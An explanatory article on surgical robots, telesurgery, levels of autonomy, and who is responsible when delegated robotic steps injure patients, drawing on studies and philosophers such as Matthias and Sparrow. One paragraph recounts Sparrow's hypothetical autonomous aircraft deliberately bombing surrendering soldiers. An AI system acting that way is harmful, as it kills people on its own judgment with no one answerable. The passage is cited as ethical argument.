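# Human responsibility in surgery as robots gain autonomy and surgeons operate remotely

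## Surgical robots, remote surgery and what it means to be responsible

A surgical robot moves surgical instruments or holds them steady under the control of a surgeon, software, or both. Most of the robots now in hospitals are teleoperated, meaning the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and motorised arms repeat those movements inside the patient with long, thin instruments. The best-known model is the da Vinci, from the American company Intuitive. Surgeons have performed more than 12 million procedures with it, according to a company figure cited in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026).

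Two changes are making it harder to say who is responsible for harm in robotic surgery. Software is taking over steps that surgeons used to decide and perform. Some surgeons also now practise telesurgery, operating over a communication network on a patient at another site, sometimes in another country.

### The path of one hand movement

Teleoperated surgical robots have much the same equipment from one model to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2015), which regulates medical devices, describes a console for the surgeon, a bedside cart with the jointed arms, and a separate cart for supporting equipment such as the light source and suction pumps. *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research* (D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail in its review of a decade of work on retired da Vinci machines whose internal signals researchers can read and change. The console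 has two handles, a viewer with a separate picture for each eye, a tray of foot pedals, and a head sensor that detects whether an operator is there. On the patient's side, three arms carry instruments and a fourth carries the endoscope, the camera that goes into the body. Controller boxes hold the electronics that connect the two sides.

Suppose the surgeon moves her right hand two centimetres to the left. The console measures the new position of the handle. The controller turns that reading into a target for the tip of the instrument, often after scaling down the movement and filtering out hand tremor. It then calculates how each joint of the arm must move to reach the target, and motors move the joints. The endoscope films the instrument, and the surgeon watches the result in the viewer and adjusts. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, point out that the joint calculation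 could already count as a form of automation, since the surgeon never sees it. But the robot makes only the movements she asks for.

Yip and Das describe how assistants at the bedside help the surgeon by holding tissue out of the way, applying staples and running the suction by hand. So even in an ordinary robotic operation, with everyone in one room, the physical work is divided between a surgeon who isn't touching the patient and assistants who are.

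### Stretching the path over a network

When the console and the robot are in the same operating room, a cable usually connects them. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* gives the da Vinci and Medtronic's Hugo as examples. Telesurgery replaces the cable with a network. Equipment at the surgeon's end must package and send the commands, equipment at the patient's end must compress the video and send it back, and each step adds delay.

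The best-known early remote operation took place on 7 September 2001 and is named after the aviator Charles Lindbergh. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) reports that surgeons in a Manhattan office used the ZEUS robot to free the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg over a dedicated fibre-optic connection. The Strasbourg team inserted the ports, applied the clips and took the gallbladder out, and two surgeons there stood ready to stop the robot, according to CancerNetwork.

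The people with the patient in Strasbourg matter as much to the question of responsibility as the surgeon's distance from the patient. If a surgeon beside the patient (the local surgeon) can finish the operation without the remote surgeon, it is called telesurgical support. Full telesurgery means that nobody at the patient's site could take over as surgeon. Newspaper headlines about record distances rarely make clear which of these took place.

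*Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* defines latency as the time from when the remote surgeon moves the input device to when that surgeon sees the instrument move on the monitor. Marescaux and colleagues used much the same definition in 2001 and measured 155 milliseconds. Many later figures cover only part of this delay. In the Chinese phase I trial *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, for instance, the network round trip averaged about 38 milliseconds, video encoding and decoding took another 20, and display took 21. The 38 milliseconds is not comparable with the 155 because it covers only the network.

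Telesurgery stayed rare for a long time after 2001. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* attributes this to unreliable long-distance networks, lack of training, imprecise robots, cost and fears about cybersecurity. Marescaux and colleagues put the cost of a suitable point-to-point line at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, on top of about $1 million for a robot.

### Six levels of autonomy

In the Lindbergh operation, software chose none of the movements. How much the software chooses is a separate question from how far away the surgeon is. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a scale for it, using the levels engineers apply to self-driving cars as a precedent. Its example of Level 3 was a powered artificial leg. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) placed a surgical robot at the same level, the TSolution One,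 which prepares bone for hip and knee implants.

| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements, scaled or unscaled. | A surgeon dissects tissue with a da Vinci. |
| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains. | The surgeon moves a bone cutter on the MAKO arm, which resists at the edge of the planned area. |
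| 2: Task autonomy | A person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out. | The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go; the robot sews while the surgeon watches. |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Software generates a strategy, and a person selects or approves it. | The TSolution One plans the cut for one patient's bone and mills it under supervision. |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises (hypothetical). |
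| 5: Full autonomy | The robot needs no human. | A "robotic surgeon" performs any operation that a general surgeon could (hypothetical). |

The important boundary for responsibility is between Levels 1 and 2, which Yang and colleagues describe as a change from continuous to discrete control. Up to Level 1, the surgeon's hand directs every movement, even when the robot resists. From Level 2 on, she hands over part of the operation (a delegated step). The robot determines the movements while she watches and intervenes if necessary. She still decides to start the step, but she doesn't choose the needle's exact path.

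Writers apply the scale differently. Lee and colleagues start theirs at Level 1 and put fully surgeon-controlled machines like the da Vinci there, though by Yang's definitions these belong at Level 0. The disagreement about the upper levels is more serious. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on the digital operating room, assigns Level 4 to robotic bone milling and to laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then cuts in a programmed sequence. Jacobs also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4. But Lee and colleagues reviewed the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and found none above Level 3.

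A robot's level of autonomy depends largely on whether one grades by who moves the tool or by who makes the medical decision. Yang and colleagues reserve Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, so a machine that mills a cavity according to a plan the surgeon has approved does not qualify, however little she touches it. Lee's grading is closer to the original scale. Even so, the level is a poor guide to blame without knowing who drew up the plan, who approved it and who could have stopped the cut. It is also a poor guide to danger because, as Lee and colleagues caution, the risk depends on the procedure.

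Distance and autonomy can vary independently. The Lindbergh surgeons were an ocean away from their patient and worked at Level 0, while a surgeon using the TSolution One stands in the same room and watches a Level 3 robot mill the thigh bone. The CorPath GRX, which doctors use to steer devices through blood vessels, combines a joystick at a remote workspace with a set of automated movements, and Lee and colleagues grade it at Level 2. Distance and autonomy combine most awkwardly when the network fails during telesurgery, because the remote surgeon can no longer control the instruments, and either software or somebody at the bedside has to determine what they do next.

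### Senses of responsibility

In their report on the first transatlantic operation, Marescaux and colleagues asked whether a surgeon should be liable for errors caused by transmission delays or equipment failure, and they proposed an international committee to settle the rules. The question is hard to answer partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another.

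In the most basic sense, being responsible for something means having caused it. A surgeon whose scissors open an artery has caused the bleeding, even if she did everything right, and a faulty motor can cause the same bleeding. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care of a particular person. A surgeon, unlike a stranger in the corridor, takes on this duty when she takes on the patient, so she has it before anything has gone wrong.

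In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (2019), O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues distinguish three further senses of responsibility, which apply after harm has occurred. They define accountability as a system's capacity to explain its actions, and for a robot they propose something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store inputs, internal states and outputs. They concede that such a log might not be enough, because a complex learning system can remain opaque even to someone with the full record. After an injury, the sense of accountability that matters most is a person's duty to explain a decision and answer for it. A log can help with the explanation, but a patient's family cannot question it or hold it responsible for the result.

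Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Under the law that O'Sullivan and colleagues describe, a robot can't be liable, however autonomous it is. The manufacturer is liable if the machine was defective, the operator if they made a medical error or misused the machine, and whoever maintained it if the maintenance was at fault. A person can be liable without having done anything morally wrong, and insurers end up paying much of the compensation.

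Culpability is guilt that can justify punishment. O'Sullivan and colleagues tie it to an act that someone freely and intentionally chose, or did not take the trouble to avoid. A robot has no free will or conscience in any sense that a court now recognises, so they look for culpability among the people who make, distribute, own and operate it.

### Control, knowledge and a bile duct

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person fairly, and both go back at least to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and that the outcome depended on what she did. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what might follow, or should have known, so ignorance that results from carelessness doesn't excuse her.

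Gallbladder removal, the operation the Lindbergh team performed, is a simple test case. The gallbladder drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct and leave the common duct intact, but the two can look alike when the abdomen is inflamed. Suppose a surgeon operating in the ordinary way, with the patient in front of her, cuts the common duct by mistake.

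The surgeon caused the injury and had a duty of care. She also had control, since her hand closed the scissors and she could have paused, called a colleague or switched to an open operation. Knowledge is harder to judge, because she believed she was cutting the right duct. It depends on what a careful surgeon in her place would have checked. If she skipped the usual steps for identifying the anatomy, she is responsible for her ignorance and blame is fair. If she took those steps and the patient's ducts ran in a rare pattern that would have misled almost anyone, she does not meet the knowledge condition and has a good excuse. She is still accountable, because the patient is owed an explanation and she is the person who can give it.

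If a broken part snaps the instrument shut while her hand is still, the control condition fails instead. She didn't cut the duct in any sense that deserves blame, although investigators will want to know whether she had ignored a warning.

This case is manageable because the same person has both control and knowledge, and stands next to the patient. In the Lindbergh operation, the surgeons in New York dissected the duct and the team in Strasbourg applied the clips, so a wrong clip would have raised questions about what each team could see and what each had told the other. Delegating a step to a robot divides control and knowledge differently, because the surgeon may know the anatomy well but not choose the movement that injures it. O'Sullivan and colleagues, citing the philosopher Andreas Matthias, accept that an operator with reduced control may be less responsible for the damage, or not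 liable at all. That may be fair to the operator, but it leaves open whether anyone else has both the control and the knowledge that responsibility requires.

### Practice in late 2026

In most clinical telesurgery today, a remote surgeon directly controls the instruments, with a team at the bedside. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) published the first randomised trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, which assigned 72 patients in China to telesurgery or local robotic surgery. None of the 32 patients who had telesurgery needed a switch to local control, but a local surgeon and a back-up console were in place each time. The trial is good evidence for telesurgical support over well-prepared lines but no evidence for full telesurgery, and 32 operations are too few to show how often a rare failure would occur.

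Surgical robots in clinical use have limited autonomy. Of the 49 FDA-cleared robots that Lee and colleagues classified, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Autonomous surgery on soft tissue, which moves and deforms during an operation, is still mostly limited to the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients in its field.

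## How decisions pass from the surgeon to the software

A level of autonomy is a single number, but a surgeon who delegates part of an operation gives up several decisions, rarely all at once. IEC/TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report on medical devices with some autonomy from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment. It divides a task into four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

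Clipping the cystic duct shut during a gallbladder removal involves four tasks. Generating options means working out where the clip could safely go, and selecting means choosing one of those places. Executing means placing the clip there, and monitoring means checking that it has closed on the right duct and stayed shut. A surgeon operating by hand does all four, perhaps without noticing that they are separate, whereas automation divides them between the surgeon and the software.

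| Kind of automation | Generate | Select | Execute | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor filtering and motion scaling | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot smoothing or shrinking her movements | Surgeon |
| Boundary around a permitted region | Surgeon | Surgeon, from the movements the boundary allows | Surgeon, with the robot resisting at the edge | Surgeon, while the robot tracks the tool |
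| Approved bone-cutting plan | Surgeon, software or both, before the cut | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, while the robot tracks its own position |
| Learned policy in soft tissue | Software | Surgeon selects the task; software selects the movements | Robot | Surgeon and software |

A robot can take over all of execution, the most visible of the four functions, while the surgeon still makes the most important choice.

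### Smoothing the hand and fencing the tool

Tremor filtering and motion scaling take the least control from the surgeon. If she sets the scaling at three to one, three centimetres of hand movement become one centimetre at the tip of the instrument. The software determines which part of her movement is tremor and removes it. She doesn't approve each correction, but she can intervene at any moment because the instrument stops when her hand stops. Some robots, such as the Steady Hand robot, instead steady the instrument by pushing back as the surgeon guides it, in proportion to the force at the tip, so the surgeon and the robot jointly determine its path.

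*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that divide the workspace into safe, close, boundary and forbidden regions. When the surgeon moves a cutting tool towards tissue that she shouldn't damage, the robot resists, more strongly as the tool gets closer. The paper gives the dental robot Yomi as an example of this kind of shared control.

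The surgeon still generates and selects every movement, but from a smaller set. She approves the map of regions before the cutting begins, and from then on the robot calculates how hard to resist her movements. She can back away or stop at any time, but pushing past the boundary is harder, as intended when the map is right. If the bone has shifted since the robot located it, the boundary may be a few millimetres off, and the robot will enforce it just as firmly. The map she approved half an hour earlier can then prevent her from making a cut she now judges to be correct.

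### Carrying out an approved plan

In a knee replacement, the surgeon makes a series of flat cuts at the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone so that the implant sits flush. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's commercial knee robots as mainly assistive. They constrain the saw or follow a planned path under continuous supervision, and they have little ability to perceive changes during the operation and adapt the plan. The surgeon approves the position and angle of each cut in advance. Some robots, such as the TSolution One, then mill the bone themselves along the approved plan, and the surgeon's choice during the cut is mostly whether to let the robot continue or stop it.

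Software may also have drawn up the plan. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues considered the most sophisticated robots in use when they wrote to be stereotactic machines, which position instruments by three-dimensional coordinates. These robots produce several strategies, and the surgeon must choose one before the robot acts. In the IEC's terms, generating has passed to the software, while selecting remains with the surgeon. The value of her selection depends on whether she can tell a good plan from a bad one and whether she can reject them all. If the software offers three poor plans, she can pick the best of them, but the software has already limited her choice.

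This arrangement suits bone because bone is rigid, so a plan based on a scan from a week earlier still fits on the day of surgery. Soft tissue changes shape from the first cut, so a person or the software has to keep making decisions after the surgeon has approved the plan.

### Letting the software choose the movements

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or a program can learn it from examples. Some recent learned policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes such a model as a "copilot" for surgeons who operate through an endoscope, and uses the IEC's four functions to specify what it may do.

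In one example, the surgeon tells the robot to hold back a flap of the organ's lining with forceps. The model assesses how the tissue has deformed, where the instruments are and where the next cut should go to work out a direction for each instrument. The surgeon has selected the task, but the software generates the possible movements, selects among them within safety limits approved beforehand, and executes them. It also monitors the tissue and its own uncertainty. The surgeon watches and can override or stop the robot at any time.

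Wang and colleagues say the surgeon would retain responsibility for decisions at the level of the task. That division is sensible, but it leaves out harm caused by the smaller choices the software makes while carrying out the task. Suppose a surgeon correctly orders the robot to hold back a flap of tissue, and the robot tears it by pulling at a slightly wrong angle. The angle was one of many choices the software made in that second, and the surgeon never saw it as a choice. The article is a proposal rather than a trial, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

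### Bowel, gallbladder and kidney

The best-known early experiments on soft tissue used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew bowel in living pigs. Lu and colleagues count two as landmarks. In 2016, STAR sewed soft tissue under supervision and was more consistent than human surgeons. In 2022, it joined two ends of small bowel by keyhole surgery and could recover from disturbances. The later experiments with SRT-H, model kidneys and artificial knees involved different tasks, and none used a living animal.

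SRT-H, a system from 2025, performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on organs outside the body. Its two layers both learned by imitating demonstrations. The upper layer plans the next step and describes it in words, and the lower layer turns those words into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the upper layer can issue a correction. The software therefore does much of the selecting and monitoring as well as the execution, since it chooses the next small step and decides whether the last one needs another attempt.

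Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, found this adaptability impressive but deliberately avoided the approach when they built a robot to cut tumours out of kidneys. That approach relies on the system noticing its mistakes. A misplaced stitch or clip is visible, but a cut that strays into a tumour often goes unnoticed until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later, when cancer cells may already have spread. In the IEC's terms, neither the surgeon nor the software can fully monitor the cut while it is happening, so Kilmer and colleagues put the human effort into selection.

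Researchers tested the robot on model kidneys cast from the CT scans of four patients and made of hydrogel, a water-based gel that conducts electricity. One arm carried a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other held the tumour with a vacuum gripper. The robot was meant to remove the tumour together with a surrounding 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue. Before each cut, the camera captured the visible surface, a neural network inferred the hidden shape of the tumour, and the software drew a cutting path on a screen. The cutting arm could not move until a human supervisor approved the path. If the supervisor rejected it, the robot captured the surface again and made a new plan.

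The robot removed eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them, and the thickness of the layer of healthy tissue was off by an average of 1.61 millimetres. The supervisor sent back 20 plans, usually because the network's picture of the kidney differed from what the supervisor could see. Eight of those plans came from one operation, and in two operations the supervisor sent back none. The vacuum gripper failed to hold the tumour three times, and someone had to re-engage it by hand.

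So the robot and its supervisor achieved the 100% success rate together. Kilmer and colleagues did not let the robot carry out the 20 rejected plans, so nobody knows how many would have cut into the tumour. In a comparison, the same robot planned all its deep cuts from one image taken at the start, as if the tissue would keep its shape. It failed on all four kidneys. It punctured three tumours, and the supervisor halted the fourth operation when the tools came too close together. Kilmer and colleagues attribute the failures to tissue stretching as the gripper pulled, which is plausible. But the supervisor also had no new plans to reject in this version, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of taking new images from the benefit of having a person check what the robot detected.

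A specialist surgeon also removed one tumour from each of the four models by hand, all successfully. The surgeon took just under four minutes on average, compared with the robot's twelve, and removed less than half as much kidney, but came within a millimetre of the tumour every time. The robot's closest approach averaged 2.17 millimetres. Because there were so few operations, Kilmer and colleagues don't claim that either was statistically better. The gel didn't bleed, and they list bleeding among the events that their program cannot yet handle.

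### Six cuts in an artificial knee

The 2026 bone experiment replaced the human checkpoint with rules in the software. Lu and colleagues trained their system, ArthroCut, on recordings of 21 complete knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The recordings lined up scans, video, the tracked positions of bone and tool, and the robot's commands. ArthroCut still receives the planned position of each cut, but it chooses the sequence of commands to move, align and cut. A filter blocks commands that make no sense, such as cutting before the tool is aligned.

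They tested it on a bench with a knee prosthesis and artificial bone, in seven runs of six cuts each, and counted a cut as successful if it deviated from the planned surface by no more than 1.5 millimetres on average. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs. The cut across the top of the shin bone and a bevelled cut at the back of the thigh bone each succeeded in only four. When they fitted the implant, it sat flush on the thigh bone but left a small gap at the shin. Five other policies trained on the same recordings did worse, succeeding in at most four of the seven runs on any cut.

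Lu and colleagues report an average success rate of 86% per cut, but a patient needs all six cuts to succeed. The two least reliable cuts each failed three times across seven knees, so between one and four of the knees had six good cuts, depending on how many of those failures occurred in the same knee. Lu and colleagues do not report how often a person intervened, so readers cannot tell how much the result depended on human help.

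### Who holds the camera

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. In about 70% of them, the robot guided the endoscope. In the rest, it handled tools, for instance to pull tissue taut, suck away blood or help with suturing. One camera system that adjusted to the stage of the task cut the time needed by about a quarter. Surgeons often reported less mental and physical effort.

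About 62% of the studies, though, used physical models, and the rest were split evenly between simulation and dead tissue, so none were done on patients. Colan and colleagues also left out 41 papers that did not measure effects on the people involved, so their sample is better evidence about workload than about the field as a whole.

Letting software move the camera can cause harm even though no blade is involved, because the surgeon monitors everything else through the camera's picture. If the software follows the instruments and leaves a bleeding vessel just outside the frame, she has lost part of the monitoring without agreeing to hand it over.

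### What regulators have cleared

Surgeons delegate much less to the robots that regulators have allowed into hospitals than to the robots in these experiments. Lee and colleagues graded most FDA-cleared robots at Level 1 and none above Level 3. These grades are the reviewers' own. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that no universal standard defines levels of autonomy for surgical robots. Their scale puts the da Vinci at Level 2, while Yang's puts it at Level 0.

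Lee's count stops in 2023, and the evidence for later years is less direct. Kilmer and colleagues write in 2026 that autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research, with ethical and regulatory concerns among the barriers. Lu and colleagues describe the commercial knee robots of 2026 as mostly assistive. Wachs (2026) gives a similar account in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, a record of a December 2025 meeting of surgeons, engineers, companies and government agencies in Indianapolis. The speaker from Intuitive presented AI for planning before an operation, guidance during it and analysis afterwards. An official from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, described a programme to stimulate the development of autonomous surgical robots.

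This evidence does not update the count of clearances, and another Level 2 or Level 3 device could well have reached the market since 2023. A cleared robot that chooses its own cuts in soft tissue is much less likely, because the researchers closest to the problem were still working on gel kidneys in 2026. The workshop concluded that autonomy in medicine will arrive gradually and remain centred on people.

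### Does more autonomy mean less oversight?

Yang and colleagues wrote that human oversight decreases as a medical robot becomes more autonomous. But Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *A Review on the Form and Complexity of Human–Robot Interaction*, describe a continuing debate over whether greater autonomy will reduce human involvement at all.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues object that the word "oversight" suggests surgery is heading towards operating rooms without people. Even with the most autonomous robots they knew of, people prepared the patient, positioned them relative to the robot, kept them stable, set the procedure's parameters and chose the robot's strategy. The surgeon's role shifts from performing the operation to overseeing it, while the support staff remain essential. The researchers expect performance, oversight and support to be divided increasingly among the surgeon, the staff,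 the robot and, through it, the manufacturer.

A robot that can't see the whole patient depends on support staff to position the body correctly. If they don't, it may carry out a good plan in the wrong place. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite an analysis of reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013 that attributed almost as many problems to poor positioning of the patient (6.3%) as to operator error (7.1%). Those figures come mostly from an era of surgeon-controlled robots, so they aren't evidence that positioning errors increase with autonomy.

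The kidney experiment is a better test, and on the whole it supports Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues. The robot chose every cutting path, but using it required human work that cutting with scissors does not. The supervisor approved 77 plans and rejected 20 in about 96 minutes of operating, roughly one decision a minute. An assistant kept control of the cutter's power cable and of the setting that allowed the arms to accept commands. Somebody also had to switch on the electric cutter by hand, because the software couldn't control it.

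Yang's claim still holds in one respect. During each cut, the supervisor could stop the needle but not steer it, and so had less control over the movement than a surgeon at a console has, despite checking decisions more often. Whether a supervisor can react in time is a separate problem. The frequent checking may also be partly due to the system being a prototype. Kilmer and colleagues already suggest using the network's estimate of its own uncertainty to trigger a new plan automatically, which would leave the supervisor less to check.

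The argument from support staff also has a weakness. Nurses and assistants position patients and prepare them for surgery whether or not a robot is involved, so they could still be present even if humans scrutinized the cutting itself much less. In an earlier comment, *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) had themselves accepted that the human role would change and might "even decrease". The most autonomous robots they discussed still needed a surgeon's approval before acting, so their evidence can't settle what would happen at Levels 4 and 5.

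*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends, among other measures, universal standards for levels of autonomy in healthcare robots, to make it clearer who is responsible when people and machines share a task. Standard levels would at least stop one writer from calling a machine Level 0 while another calls it Level 2. But the kidney robot would still get a single grade, and readers couldn't tell from it that one person approved the path, another held the power cable, and neither could see the edge of the tumour.

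## Why responsibility becomes harder to assign as control is shared

If the kidney robot had cut into a tumour in a real patient, assigning blame could have gone wrong in three ways. Perhaps nobody would have had both the control and the knowledge that fair blame requires, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Perhaps the supervisor, the hospital and the developers would each have contributed a little, with nobody's share large enough to explain the harm. Or perhaps everyone would have blamed the supervisor, who would have been closest to the accident but had little control over it.

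### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that we hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. He explains the rule in terms of control. The operating manual tells the operator how the machine will react, so she can use it as she decides. The rule applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because we don't expect candles to explode.

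Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the cost.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns from the ground it has already crossed which terrain is safe, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it had gathered after landing. Matthias thinks such cases will become more common, because people want machines for tasks too complicated for fixed programs.

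Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer of this risk, or if the aircraft has learned to make choices they could not foresee. The commanding officer is not to blame if the aircraft really chose its own target. Nor can we blame the aircraft, because we can only punish something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

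Together, the two papers give an argument in five steps:

1. We can fairly blame a person for harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. The people behind a machine have that control only if they can predict or determine how it will behave.
3. Nobody can predict or determine what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
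5. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

In *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024) reviewed 66 publications on the ethics of surgical robots. They report that most authors who discuss responsibility think assigning it must always be possible, and that the main variable is how much meaningful control people have over the device.

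### A milled bone and a torn artery

Suppose a robot mills a thigh bone along a fixed plan that the surgeon approved, and the cavity is four millimetres too deep. The argument's claim that nobody could predict the machine's behaviour is false here, because the robot's job was to follow the plan. Investigators can therefore compare the plan with the cavity. If they match, the plan was wrong, and the surgeon who approved it is responsible for it, perhaps along with the company whose software drew it. If they don't match, either the robot departed from its specification or somebody located the bone wrongly or let it move. Finding out which may take months, but each explanation involves people who had some control.

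Suppose a surgeon removing a gallbladder delegates one step to a learned policy: clearing the fat from around the artery that supplies the organ. The policy pulls at an angle that a good surgeon would have avoided. The artery tears, and the patient loses a lot of blood before the surgeon can clamp it. She had followed the instructions for use, and the developer had tested the policy on hundreds of organs without seeing this mistake. The case is hypothetical, but SRT-H has already performed related tasks on gallbladders outside the body.

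The claim about prediction is much more plausible here. The angle came from numerical weights that the software adjusted during training, not from the surgeon's choice or a rule the developer wrote. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes because people can test a network's behavior but can't inspect what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn. Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, likewise write that nobody can readily tell which features of the input led a deep network to its output.

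Even so, the claim holds less often than Matthias suggests. His strongest examples are machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office building. These machines have to make mistakes to improve, and the manufacturer can't test in advance what they will later learn to do. But a developer can freeze a surgical policy's weights before selling it, so that every hospital receives the policy that the developer tested. If the tests left out fragile arteries or inflamed tissue, the developer may be to blame for not knowing how the policy would handle them.

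Matthias also sets too high a standard for prediction. He dismisses statistical knowledge as useless for assigning responsibility because it can't guarantee against errors, but surgeons rely on such knowledge all the time. In traditional thyroid removal, Rudzicz and Saqur put the risk of permanent hypoparathyroidism (a hormone deficiency) and of injury to a nerve that serves the voice box at 1% to 2%. A surgeon can't tell which patients will be harmed, but she is still responsible for deciding that the operation is worth the risk. If tests had shown that the policy tore an artery in one operation out of 300, the people who chose to use it would have been responsible for that decision too.

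A narrower gap in responsibility remains when the policy causes a tear that careful testing didn't reveal and that the surgeon had no reasonable chance to prevent. One could call the tear an accident. But if a human surgeon had caused it by pulling at the same angle, that surgeon might have been careless, and the patient would have had someone to blame. When the policy causes the same injury, there may be no careless person to hold responsible.

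The philosophical chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The second claim is easier to accept if such tears are very rare and patients receive an explanation and compensation than if tears become a routine result of using the robot.

Sparrow's argument applies less well to the torn artery. It concerns weapons with something like beliefs and values of their own, which he distinguishes from weapons that are merely unpredictable. Using an unpredictable weapon is like firing artillery, where shells sometimes land off target and the officer who gave the order remains responsible. A policy that misjudges an angle is closer to a stray shell than to an aircraft that decides to kill prisoners, so by Sparrow's reasoning, whoever chose to use the policy should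 be held responsible for the tear.

His remarks about human approval are more relevant to surgery. He points out that a fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but still rely on a computer that labels other aircraft as friends or enemies. The kidney robot's supervisor similarly relied on a neural network's inference of a tumour's hidden shape when approving paths around it.

### When many people contribute a little

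Current telesurgery mostly avoids this kind of responsibility gap, because the remote surgeon chooses the instruments' movements. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* notes that current robots for children's surgery, such as the da Vinci Xi, contain no autonomous or self-learning AI. Responsibility in telesurgery is still hard to assign because so many people are involved.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the "problem of many hands" in the 1990s, using the example of a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells the case. If a technician rapidly entered a particular wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not. Technicians then repeated the dose. There were six known accidents with massive overdoses. Nissenbaum argued that so many programmers and executives had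 worked on the machine that it was hard to see which individuals were responsible.

In telesurgery, the people involved may work for different organisations. Suppose the picture freezes for half a second and the remote surgeon tears a vessel. She had noticed two shorter freezes and carried on. The network operator had rerouted traffic that morning without telling the hospital. The hospital had tested the connection the day before, but only when traffic was light. The developer had set the freeze warning to sound only after a full second. Any of them might have prevented the injury, and each can truthfully say that their own part would have been harmless without the others.

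The paediatric review extends responsibility to the bedside assistant, the nurses, the technical staff and the hospital. *In the Hands of a Robot*, a review of the legal side of robotic surgery, predicts "a lot of finger-pointing" between the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer.

Unlike the people around the torn artery, these people had relevant control and knowledge, but each had only part of it. Sometimes each person's share is small and nobody deserves much blame. At other times one person made a serious mistake, such as an engineer who knew about the freezing and kept quiet, but it is hard to detect because so many others were involved. After an accident, people expect an account of what happened, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that giving one gets harder as systems become more complex. Good records would help to identify the engineer, but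 they would help much less with the torn artery, because even a perfect record might show only that everyone had acted reasonably.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

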